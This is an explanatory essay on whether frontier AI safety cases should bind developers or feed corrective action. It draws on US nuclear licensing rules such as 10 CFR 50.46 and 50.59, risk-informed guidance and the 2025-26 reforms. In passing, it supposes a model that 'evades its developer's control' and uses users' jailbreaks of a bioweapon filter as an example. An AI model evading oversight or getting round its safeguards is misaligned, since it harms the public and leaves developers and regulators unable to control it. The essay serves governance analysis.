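# The legal status of frontier AI safety cases: compliance requirement or input to corrective action

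## What a safety case is and what legal effects it can have

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough to use for a given purpose and under given conditions, together with the evidence for that conclusion. Operators of nuclear power stations, petrochemical plants and railways write them, as do makers of aircraft and self-driving cars. In recent years, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun applying the idea to frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The developer normally prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision.

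Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to build them for frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) connect their spread with accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the system as a whole.

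A company can write a safety case for its own use. Once a legislature or regulator asks for one, it has legal effects, which can take several forms. The law can require the developer to do what the case says, or treat the case as information that helps a regulator find problems and get them fixed. This choice affects what happens when the case proves wrong, and probably also what the developer is willing to write in it.

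### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each of them for an imaginary model.

The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has one trillion parameters, and its developer trained it with 10^26 computing operations. Anyone with a free account can use it through the developer's servers, where an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also sets when the case expires. The developer allows a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for a set amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

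The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Early cases might use looser objectives, such as a qualitative statement or a capability threshold that stands in for risk. Under regulation, the regulator would typically set the objective.

The arguments connect the objectives to the facts. The sketch relies on what safety researchers call an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below a series of red lines. The evidence includes evaluation results, the expert consultation that set the red lines, and reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.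 Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on this pattern would be sound, even for near-term systems.

A safety case differs from related documents because it makes an argument. A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all of its frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one model. A developer can build a safety case on its framework, but the case must show that the company followed its policy and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, which includes defending the thresholds. A test report supplies only evidence. A system card, which developers publish alongside a new model, describes the model and summarises its tests. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments, though without the explicit structure of a safety case.

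In enforcement, a regulator reviewing a test report can ask whether the test took place and whether the results are accurate. If the developer submits a safety case, the regulator can also object that the threshold was too generous or that the test was too weak to reveal the capability, and this objection can succeed even if every number in the file is correct.

Good practice also requires the developer to keep the safety case up to date. Buhl and colleagues describe it as a living document, drafted during design and revised after release. If the case assumes that a model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate in use. The definition of a safety case does not make this a legal duty, and the legal effects described below differ largely in the consequences of such a measurement.

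### Three kinds of compliance, and correction

Suppose a developer's safety case relies on a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Six months after release, the developer measures again and finds that the filter blocks 90%.

If the law only requires the developer to submit a safety case, the developer complied when it filed. The fall to 90% is not a violation unless a separate provision requires updates. A duty to submit can still be useful. Buhl and colleagues argue that it would let regulators learn how the best developers assure safety, and practise reviewing cases before they acquire powers to block anything.

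Acceptance is more demanding, because the activity may not begin until the regulator has found the case adequate. Buhl and colleagues report this arrangement for nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways, and British offshore and nuclear law are developed examples. But acceptance alone covers only the case as it stood when the regulator approved it. If the regulator accepted a filter that worked 99% of the time and that rate later changes, the law must separately specify whether the permission remains valid.

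A requirement to file a safety case can be a short step from a requirement to have it accepted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs and later might have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators now do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A developer could file much the same document before and after that last change, but the government could now refuse to allow the run.

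Under a duty to conform, the developer must operate as the safety case describes, and departing from it is itself an offence or violation. The 90% filter now puts the developer in breach, even if nobody has been harmed and 90% would have been ample. Such a duty is attractive because a company will check a claim more carefully if the claim binds it. But the duty may also lead the company to promise less, or to describe its safeguards too vaguely for any measurement to contradict the description.

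All three are called a "compliance requirement", but an argument for one often doesn't support the others. Someone may want regulators to see safety cases without wanting them to have a veto, or may favour a veto but think it unwise to punish every later departure.

Corrective action is the process of identifying a deficiency, establishing its cause, fixing it and checking the fix. Either the operator or the regulator can start it. In this process, the drop from 99% to 90% is a finding. Users may have found a new jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards), or the original test may have been unrepresentative, and each cause needs a different repair. The safety case provides the expected result, which makes the shortfall visible, and the reasoning that now needs revision.

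The *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, describes this sequence for the agency's inspectors. When a plant operator misses a performance criterion, the inspector should examine the operator's processes to find the root cause and work out how to prevent a recurrence. The paper limits such criteria to frameworks where missing one does not in itself create an immediate safety concern. If a missed criterion would mean that a catastrophe had already begun, correction would come too late, and the argument for a decision beforehand would be much stronger. How much margin frontier AI leaves between a missed criterion and harm is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between a leaky filter and a model that evades its developer's control.

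One regime can combine these effects. The NRC's paper expressly keeps both the duty to comply with requirements and enforcement where appropriate, alongside inspection by results. An AI law could also require acceptance of the safety case before release, make switching off the filter a violation, and treat the filter's success rate as something to monitor and correct.

### Use in a negligence claim

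A safety case may also be used in court with no regulator involved. Buhl and colleagues mention that an authority could use one after the event to assess whether a developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care in releasing a model. An injured person suing the developer would want to use it for the same purpose.

According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts will often treat a defendant's violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute protects people against the kind of harm that occurred. Courts also generally give considerable weight to a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards, customs and best practices. A statutory duty to conform to a safety case would therefore seem to have consequences well beyond the regulator's penalties, since a claimant could show that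 the developer departed from its safety case, and that would go far toward proving negligence. Without such a statute, the claimant would have to persuade the court that a careful developer keeps to its safety case, which becomes easier as more developers do so.

Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a rule under which the claimant would sometimes need no such document. If a model's behaviour is closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer, rather than the claimant, might then produce the safety case, in its own defence.

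According to the abstract in The ALI Adviser, the same article argues that the prospect of liability will tend to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing novel, poorly understood risks, and that no development of legal doctrine will adequately solve this problem. This matters for corrective action because a regulator needs that information to find and fix deficiencies, but a developer has a reason to leave admissions out of its safety case if it expects them to be used against it in court.

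### How safety is judged, and what follows from the judgement

A second set of distinctions, from nuclear regulation, concerns how to decide whether a system is safe. People easily confuse these with the legal distinctions. The NRC's 1999 paper divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

A deterministic requirement is a fixed condition that must hold in specified scenarios, however likely those scenarios are. For example, a seat belt must hold in a crash at a given speed, even if such crashes are rare. But the NRC points out that choosing which accidents designers must plan for still involves an unquantified judgment about which accidents are likely enough to consider.

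Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often accidents of various severities will occur, using the chains of events that could lead to them and the probabilities of those events. NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, an introduction for the public, uses a drive to the store to distinguish the likelihood of an accident from its seriousness. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the driver fails to stop one time in 20 when this happens. A collision of this kind would then occur once in 200,000 trips. An analyst would repeat this calculation for every other chain she could think of and weight each by the injuries it causes.

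She will not think of all of them. Incomplete coverage is one of the uncertainties the NRC cites for not endorsing a "risk-based" approach, which bases decisions on the numerical result alone. It prefers risk-informed regulation, which weighs risk estimates together with deterministic requirements, safety margins and monitoring. A town council does something similar if it keeps the seat-belt rule for everyone, uses the collision estimates to choose which junction to rebuild first, and then counts accidents there to see whether the rebuilding worked.

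Independently of these distinctions, rules can be prescriptive or performance-based. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes prescriptive rules as specifying the methods an applicant must use, and performance-based rules as specifying a measurable outcome and leaving the method open. In the NRC's illustration, an inspector interested in performance asks whether the pump works, while one interested in process asks whether the maintenance technician had the training.

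None of this determines the legal effect of a safety case. The one-in-ten-million objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is probabilistic, and a legislature could make it a condition of release, a limit whose breach attracts a fine, or a figure that prompts an investigation. A deterministic requirement, such as that a model must refuse a fixed list of requests, could serve in any of those roles. The NRC rejects decisions made solely on risk numbers but allows probabilistic calculations to demonstrate compliance with criteria such as radiation dose limits, so a "risk-informed" approach can still be strict and binding. In practice the method does limit the legal options somewhat, because a court or inspector can establish that a filter was off far more easily than that a yearly probability was three in ten million rather than the one in ten million the developer had claimed.

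### The opening positions: safety cases, rules and principles

Buhl and colleagues distinguish two regulatory uses of safety cases. In the first, developers share safety cases for information, and the regulator has no formal power to penalise them or restrict release. In the second, the regulator uses safety cases to assess compliance with a duty to manage risk. This second use covers both acceptance before licensing and the retrospective assessment of negligence. A duty to conform, which they do not treat as a separate effect, would also have to fall under it.

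One alternative to using safety cases for compliance is a set of specific rules, such as mandatory tests or training techniques. Safety cases are more flexible, which helps because a regulator may not know which practices are adequate, and a rule that was sensible when written can lock in a poor method as the technology changes. Rules are easier to apply consistently, because checking a rule is fairly objective while reviewing an argument takes judgement. Rules are also often cheaper for developers and give them more legal certainty, unless a bad rule compels useless work. They take the regulator a lot of work to write and keep current but are easy to check, whereas each safety case needs its own review.

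The paper does not conclude whether rules or safety cases are more vulnerable to gaming and regulatory capture, and that seems right. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules, but they can also get a weak safety case approved by a reviewer who has no fixed standard to apply. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of rules than the review of individual cases. But subjective review leaves more room for favours, and a regulator that relies on companies to explain what safety requires may never develop its own expertise.

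Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases are well suited to judging whether releasing a frontier AI system poses unacceptable risk, because the technology changes quickly, developers hold the expertise, and those developers are few and rich enough to afford the work. They would still add rules in better-understood areas, and turn lessons from safety cases into rules for systems that have fallen behind the frontier. Their conclusion rests more on reasoning from other industries than on measured results. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective, and that critics say the method gives false assurance. They advise decision-makers not to rely on frontier AI safety cases until the methods are more robust, which suggests using them for information-sharing for now.

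*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines more generally how specific the law should be. A rule forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, while a principle requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. For AI, a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle might require that frontier systems be safe and secure. The paper places rules and principles on a spectrum and chooses a point for each requirement separately. The right point can change over time. US nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, whereas Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move in the opposite direction. They note that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the technology came out of the military, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

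"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting with principles, backed by close oversight and a rapid build-up of regulatory capacity, and adding rules as best practices emerge. The recommendation assumes that risks are poorly understood and changing, and that safety practices are immature. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and can cope with legal uncertainty. Finally, it assumes that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. The paper accepts that a rules-heavy approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed and policymakers could put them into words, if academics or others could innovate as well as the companies, or if legal certainty were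 a key aim.

The assumption about assessment matters most and looks the least secure. Judging a solution is often easier than devising one, but only for someone who knows what a good solution looks like. Buhl and colleagues expect significant disagreement over what makes a safety case adequate, and expect it to grow as systems become more capable. The two papers also do not provide independent support for each other, because Schuett, Anderljung and Leonie Koessler co-wrote both, and all of Buhl's co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

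Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system. They list this among the ways for a regulator to obtain information, separately from the power to correct company practices that violate the principles. Under this design, the principles are the binding standard, and the safety case is evidence about whether the developer has met them.

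## Fixed limits and risk-informed decisions in US reactor licensing

In US reactor licensing, the nearest equivalent of a safety case is the safety analysis report, in which a company describes its plant and presents the analyses meant to show it is safe. The binding standards are mostly in the NRC's regulations, Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and many are fixed limits. Since the 1990s the NRC has also accepted risk estimates as part of an operator's argument for changing the requirements on its plant.

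Part 50 of Title 10 sets out the traditional route to a licence. A company applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, and later for an operating licence with a final one. Part 52 lets it apply for a single combined licence instead.

### Design-basis accidents and single failures

The safety analysis report has to show that the plant can withstand a list of postulated accidents, called design-basis accidents. Examples include a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor and the sudden ejection of a control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so restrains the nuclear reaction. The analyst assumes that the accident has begun, however rare, and calculates whether the safety equipment keeps the consequences within the limits. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC regards the choice of accidents as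 a critical prerequisite because it determines which equipment needs stricter treatment and what that equipment must do.

The single-failure criterion, in Appendix A to Part 50, adds the pessimistic assumption that one component of the safety system fails in addition to the accident itself. The system must still do its job. If one pump is enough to cool the core after a pipe break, the plant needs at least two. Several failures with a common cause count as one, so two pumps fed by the same cable would not meet the criterion.

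A reviewer can check this fairly mechanically, one component at a time. But the criterion treats a valve that sticks once in 100 attempts the same as one that sticks once in 100,000. It also does not cover two independent failures that happen at the same time, even if both components are unreliable.

### The loss-of-coolant rule

Section 50.46 of Title 10 shows how a fixed limit works. Most US reactors use uranium oxide pellets sealed in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its water, the cladding heats up and reacts with steam, which makes it brittle and produces hydrogen. Very brittle cladding can shatter, and the fuel may then settle into a shape that water can't cool. An emergency core cooling system has to inject water before this happens.

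The rule dates from 1974. Its current text, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the government's online edition, sets five criteria for the calculated accident:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation may nowhere exceed 17% of the cladding's original thickness.
- The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
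- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity gives off heat.

The operator must run the calculation for enough break sizes and locations to be sure of including the worst. The range goes up to a complete severing of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends, regardless of how often such a pipe breaks.

If the worst break gives a cladding temperature of 2,150°F, the plant meets the temperature limit. At 2,210°F it fails, even if the operator shows that the pipe would break only once in a million years or that oxidation is far below 17%. In this sense, compliance with the three numerical criteria is yes-or-no. The requirement that the core remain "amenable to cooling" leaves more room for argument.

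The computer model that calculates the temperature does involve judgement. An operator can use a realistic model if it estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability that the true result would stay within the limits. This probability refers to the accuracy of the calculation, not how often accidents happen. Alternatively, the operator can build a model with features that the NRC prescribes in Appendix K.

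Section 50.46 has a procedure for errors in models. At least once a year, the operator must report every error that affects the calculated temperature. If the errors and changes add up to more than 50°F, it must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The sum ignores plus and minus signs, so errors of +30°F and -30°F count as 60°F even though the calculated temperature has not changed. This is sensible because two large errors that cancel out are still a reason to distrust the model. A strict limit can also trigger corrective action, since an operator whose corrected result exceeds one must propose immediate steps to demonstrate or restore compliance. The NRC may also restrict the reactor's operation if the operator's evaluations do not meet the rule's standards for such calculations.

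The numerical limits themselves are harder to correct. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), a history of the rule and the experiments behind it, describes the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates, chosen to preserve a core that water can cool. Surrogates can go out of date, so a plant can meet every limit in such a rule even when the limits no longer reflect current research. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria because research had identified further ways in which the cladding becomes brittle, but the old limits were still in the regulations in July 2026. People outside the agency have also challenged the limits. The NRC (2021) describes two petitions about the temperature limit, which it had combined in 2010, and in 2022 Ralph O. Meyer asked the NRC to drop both the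 temperature and oxidation limits.

### What the safety analysis report binds the operator to

The safety analysis report remains legally important after the NRC issues the licence. Section 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) controls how far a licensee may depart from the report without asking the NRC. It covers the equipment the report describes, the performance required of that equipment and the methods used to show that it will work. It also covers procedures, including the actions the report assumes operators will take and how quickly they will take them.

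An operator may change any of these on its own authority if two conditions hold. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It must also avoid all eight criteria for prior approval. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report has already evaluated;
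- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make possible an accident of a type that the report has not evaluated;
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report has not evaluated;
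- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the report's methods of evaluation.

Replacing a pump with an equally reliable one from another manufacturer would probably pass, but replacing an automatic valve with a manual one might well not, because a worker could open it late or forget to open it.

The NRC (1997) described section 50.59 as a regulatory threshold for when a change needs its approval. The section's criteria do not determine whether the change is safe. A change that improves safety overall may still need approval because it introduces a new kind of malfunction.

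Because the operator applies the criteria itself, the rule requires it to keep records. For each change it makes without approval, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it needed no amendment, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The rule dates from 1962 and was revised in 1968. In 1995 it emerged that Millstone Unit 1 had carried out refuelling outages in a way that did not match its safety analysis report, and the NRC then reconsidered how operators make changes without approval. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* links the revision that followed to concerns about whether plants conformed to their reports. That revision introduced the word "minimal", which the Commission took to mean greater than negligible, according to the NRC (1999).

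Section 50.59 in effect creates a qualified duty to conform. The operator can depart from its report if it follows the procedure, but bypassing the procedure is a violation even if the change was harmless. This seems better than an absolute duty, which would make every improvement a breach until the regulator approved it. The section covers changes that an operator decides to make, while the operator's corrective action programme covers equipment that deteriorates.

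The report is one part of the plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments that the licence depends on. The other parts include the applicable regulations, the technical specifications, the licence conditions and the operator's commitments to the NRC.

### How probability entered licensing

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first comprehensive attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at US reactors. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied probabilistic risk assessment to the chains of events that could melt the core. Its results suggested that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, combined with equipment failures and human mistakes, mattered more than a sudden break of the largest pipe, which had been the focus of licensing.

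A review panel reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had understated its uncertainties. The following year, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An analysis that starts from a list of large accidents can easily miss a sequence like this, in which people's responses make a modest leak serious.

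In August 1995, the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented its deterministic approach. Risk estimates could support removing unnecessarily conservative requirements or adding new ones. Operators still had to comply with existing rules until the agency revised them.

The policy took practical form in 1998 in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current revision is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies to changes in a plant's licensing basis that need the NRC's approval, so it takes over where section 50.59 stops an operator from acting alone. The guide is not binding, and an operator may use another method that supports the findings the NRC has to make. A proposed change should satisfy five principles:

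1. It meets the current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of providing successive protections in case one fails.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle has numerical guidelines. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel.

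| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A parallel set of guidelines covers large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Every figure in this set is ten times lower, and the change should satisfy both sets. Both derive from the Commission's 1986 safety goals, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces.

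### A proposed change, step by step

An imaginary plant has two diesel generators that supply emergency power if the grid fails. Its technical specifications allow one generator to be out of service for three days, after which the reactor must shut down. The operator wants 14 days, so that it can overhaul each generator once a year while the reactor runs. Because the change alters the technical specifications, section 50.59 does not allow the operator to approve it itself.

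All the figures in this example are invented. The plant loses grid power once in 25 years. A generator fails to work one time in 20, and if no generator works, staff fail to restore power in time to save the core on one occasion in ten. With one generator already out for overhaul, the frequency of core damage from this cause is

1/25 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 5,000 per year, or 200 in a million.

With both generators available, both have to fail, which gives another factor of 1/20 and a frequency of 10 in a million. Each day of overhaul therefore raises the annual rate by 190 in a million while it lasts. If the operator uses its full allowance under either limit, the new limit adds 11 days a year for each generator, or 22 days in all:

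190 in a million × 22/365 ≈ 11 in a million per reactor-year.

This increase is slightly above 10 in a million, so the NRC would not normally consider the request. The operator could ask for ten days instead of 14. That would add 14 days a year in total and raise the risk by about 7 in a million. The NRC could consider that increase if the plant's total risk from all causes were below 100 in a million.

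The operator could also keep the 14 days and hire a mobile generator for each overhaul. If the generator works nine times in ten, the core-damage frequency during an overhaul falls from 200 to 20 in a million. Averaged over the year, the increase is about 0.6 in a million, below the lowest threshold. If one core-damage accident in 20 led to a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 0.03 in a million, also well below its threshold of 0.1.

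The other principles still apply. The operator must confirm that the longer overhaul breaks no regulation, and must justify spending longer in a condition where one more failure could leave the plant without emergency power. The NRC allows such conditions for short periods, but expects an operator that wants to extend them to show that the plant keeps its defence in depth.

The mobile generator helps, but somebody has to connect it during a blackout, and the NRC prefers built-in equipment to measures that depend on people. The calculation also treats the failures as independent. If the mobile generator draws fuel from the same contaminated tank as the remaining diesel, its assumed failure rate of one in ten is far too low.

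For the safety margins, the operator has to show that the plant still meets the codes and the limits in its safety analysis, such as the 2,200°F limit after a pipe break. Afterwards it must track how often the generators fail. The monitoring has to reveal deterioration long before it threatens public health. If the generators failed one time in 10 and the analysis had assumed one in 20, the operator would have to revisit the calculation.

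A cladding temperature of 2,210°F fails the loss-of-coolant limits, but the first result, an increase of 11 in a million against a guideline of 10, only invites closer scrutiny, because the NRC treats the guideline boundaries as indicative and deliberately blurs them. The operator may argue that its assumptions were too pessimistic or that the change has benefits outside the calculation.

The numerical guidelines are a starting point for discussion when the NRC judges a change, but a firm limit when operators approve changes themselves. An operator that exceeds them cannot treat them as met, and has to send the case to the NRC if it wants to argue further. Anyone designing a threshold for safety cases would need to decide who applies it before deciding how strict to make it.

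### Why the regulator kept both

The main arguments for fixed limits are that, like other rules, they give a company certainty and are easy for an inspector or a court to enforce. They also give the company less to gain from assuming that large pipes rarely break.

The first argument for risk assessment is that it makes safety effort proportionate to risk. Fixed rules can require great expense to guard against a very rare event while neglecting a common one. A risk assessment lets the operator and regulator concentrate on the equipment that contributes most to the danger, which sometimes means adding requirements. It can also identify combinations of individually minor failures that lists of design-basis accidents omit.

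Its weakness is that the result depends on the model. Failure rates are uncertain, and experts disagree about how to represent human behaviour or failures with a common cause. The model also omits some contributors to risk. The NRC concedes, for example, that analysts cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects its plant's risk. A badly managed plant and a well-managed one could therefore have similar risk estimates, at least until poor management affected the failure data.

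Risk assessment and defence in depth can help with different kinds of unforeseen accidents. Risk assessment finds unexpected combinations of known failures. Defence in depth provides some protection against mechanisms that nobody has thought of, which are missing from both the risk model and the traditional analysis. For example, a containment building may hold back radioactive material even if nobody predicted the accident that released it.

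The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, and only where defence in depth and safety margins remain sufficient. It had considered a broader policy that would have let operators remove any measure not strictly necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum the agency must assure regardless of cost, if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than its benefits justified. It decided against this, citing uncertainties in the analysis and the new safety issues that kept emerging even in a mature industry.

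The NRC also restricts trade-offs within the risk figures. An operator that bundles several changes should not offset a higher risk from a fairly common fault with a lower risk from a rare earthquake, even if the total risk is unchanged. It also cannot split a large increase into smaller increases that look harmless, because the NRC expects the decision to account for their cumulative effect.

This reasoning seems sound where estimates are uncertain, but it means operators have to satisfy two systems at once. The main dispute now is how large that burden should be.

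### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The largest completed change to the licensing framework is Part 53, which the Commission affirmed on 25 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as an optional route that leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place.

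According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), Parts 50 and 52 mostly use risk assessment as a complement, whereas Part 53 makes it central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security. Applicants propose their own overall measures of risk and the objectives the plant should meet, but operators do not have to demonstrate continuously that they meet those objectives. The risk target is thus mainly a test for obtaining the licence, and a fluctuation in the calculated risk would not in itself put the operator in breach.

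Part 53 retains deterministic analysis. Its test for whether an operator can make a change without prior approval still refers to design-basis accidents, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal rules. The operator needs prior approval if the change would reduce defence in depth more than minimally or create a new design-basis accident.

A proposal of 1 July 2026 would bring more of this approach into the older framework. Power Magazine reports that applicants and operators could propose alternatives to fixed limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure or dose without seeking an exemption. These limits presumably include those in the loss-of-coolant rule. A new definition of "design basis event" would focus on "credible, realistic risks", so likelihood would have more influence on which accidents the deterministic analysis covers. Under section 50.59, operators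 could use risk figures to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The NRC says the risk figures would supplement the deterministic licensing basis, not replace it. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, aims for the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The change to section 50.59 may matter most for existing plants, because it would let operators make more changes without asking the NRC first. The NRC would then depend more on the quality of each operator's risk model and would see many of the decisions only afterwards. A further proposal in September had aims that include a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design and fewer routine reports and records (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

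Some of the reforms still rely on fixed numbers. Another proposal of 1 July would remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely more on explicit numerical limits. NRC officials consider the duty open-ended and subjective at very low doses. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a separate Part 57 for very small reactors, with a fixed ceiling of ten metric tons of nuclear fuel material. The NRC asked for comments on whether a performance-based criterion should replace the ceiling. The reforms appear to share the aim of making licensing predictable for applicants, and a fixed number sometimes does that better than a risk assessment.

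Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* puts savings from the July proposal at up to $1.86 billion. These forecasts come from the NRC, which is promoting the changes. Nieh argues that the old rules have not kept pace with technology or energy needs, and that the July proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism".

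Critics have focused on whether the NRC will remain an independent and competent reviewer. In 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* names the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission among the supporters, and the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy among the sceptics. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified, and some commenters feared lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and added wording to confirm that the standards had not changed.

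Staffing problems are harder to fix through wording. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Nieh has acknowledged that the reforms will depend on the skills of the staff. Reviewers need more expertise to challenge a company's choice of risk measures or the assumptions in its model than to check a calculated temperature against 2,200°F. Losing experienced staff is therefore likely to weaken risk-informed review more than it weakens the enforcement of fixed limits.

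## Corrective action after licensing and the Davis-Besse reactor

Once a reactor is running, pumps wear out, welds crack and people skip steps in procedures. The NRC requires the operator to find and fix these problems, inspects how well it does so, and intervenes further if the operator does this badly. It does not treat each fault as a sign that the plant should never have had a licence. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down. In 2001 it drafted such an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but did not issue it. A few months later, the plant's owner found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor.

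### Criterion XVI

Appendix B to Part 50, which dates from 1970, sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. They apply to all work that affects safety-related equipment, from design and purchasing to repair. Criterion XVI, on corrective action, takes up three sentences in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*. It requires the operator to have measures that ensure the following:

1. The operator promptly identifies "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, malfunctions, deficiencies and defective material.
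2. It promptly corrects them.
3. If a condition is significant, it also determines the cause and acts to prevent a repetition.
4. It documents the significant condition, the cause and the action taken, and reports them to the appropriate levels of its own management.

Suppose a technician finds that a valve in the emergency cooling system opens too slowly. She records the problem, and a colleague replaces a worn seal. If the fault could have disabled the system, the operator also has to ask why the seal wore out. The supplier may have changed the rubber, in which case other valves have the same seal and the operator needs to replace those too.

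Criterion XVI does not define "promptly" or "significant", so its effect depends largely on how the operator classifies its problems. Other parts of the appendix cover the checking of repairs. Criterion I gives quality assurance staff the authority to verify that solutions have been carried out, and requires them to have sufficient independence from cost and schedule. Criterion XVIII requires audits by people who are not directly responsible for the work, with a second audit of deficient areas where necessary.

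The law requires operators to run this process, because section 50.54(a)(1) makes carrying out the quality assurance programme a condition of every reactor's operating licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). If the seal fails again a year later because nobody looked for the cause, the operator may have violated Criterion XVI even though it repaired the valve both times. The slow valve may separately breach the technical specifications, but an operator whose equipment breaks down can still comply with Criterion XVI if it notices the faults and deals with them properly.

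Under a similar duty, the AI developer whose filter had dropped from 99% to 90% would break the law only if it failed to measure the filter, did nothing about the problem, or patched one jailbreak without investigating why the original test had missed it.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

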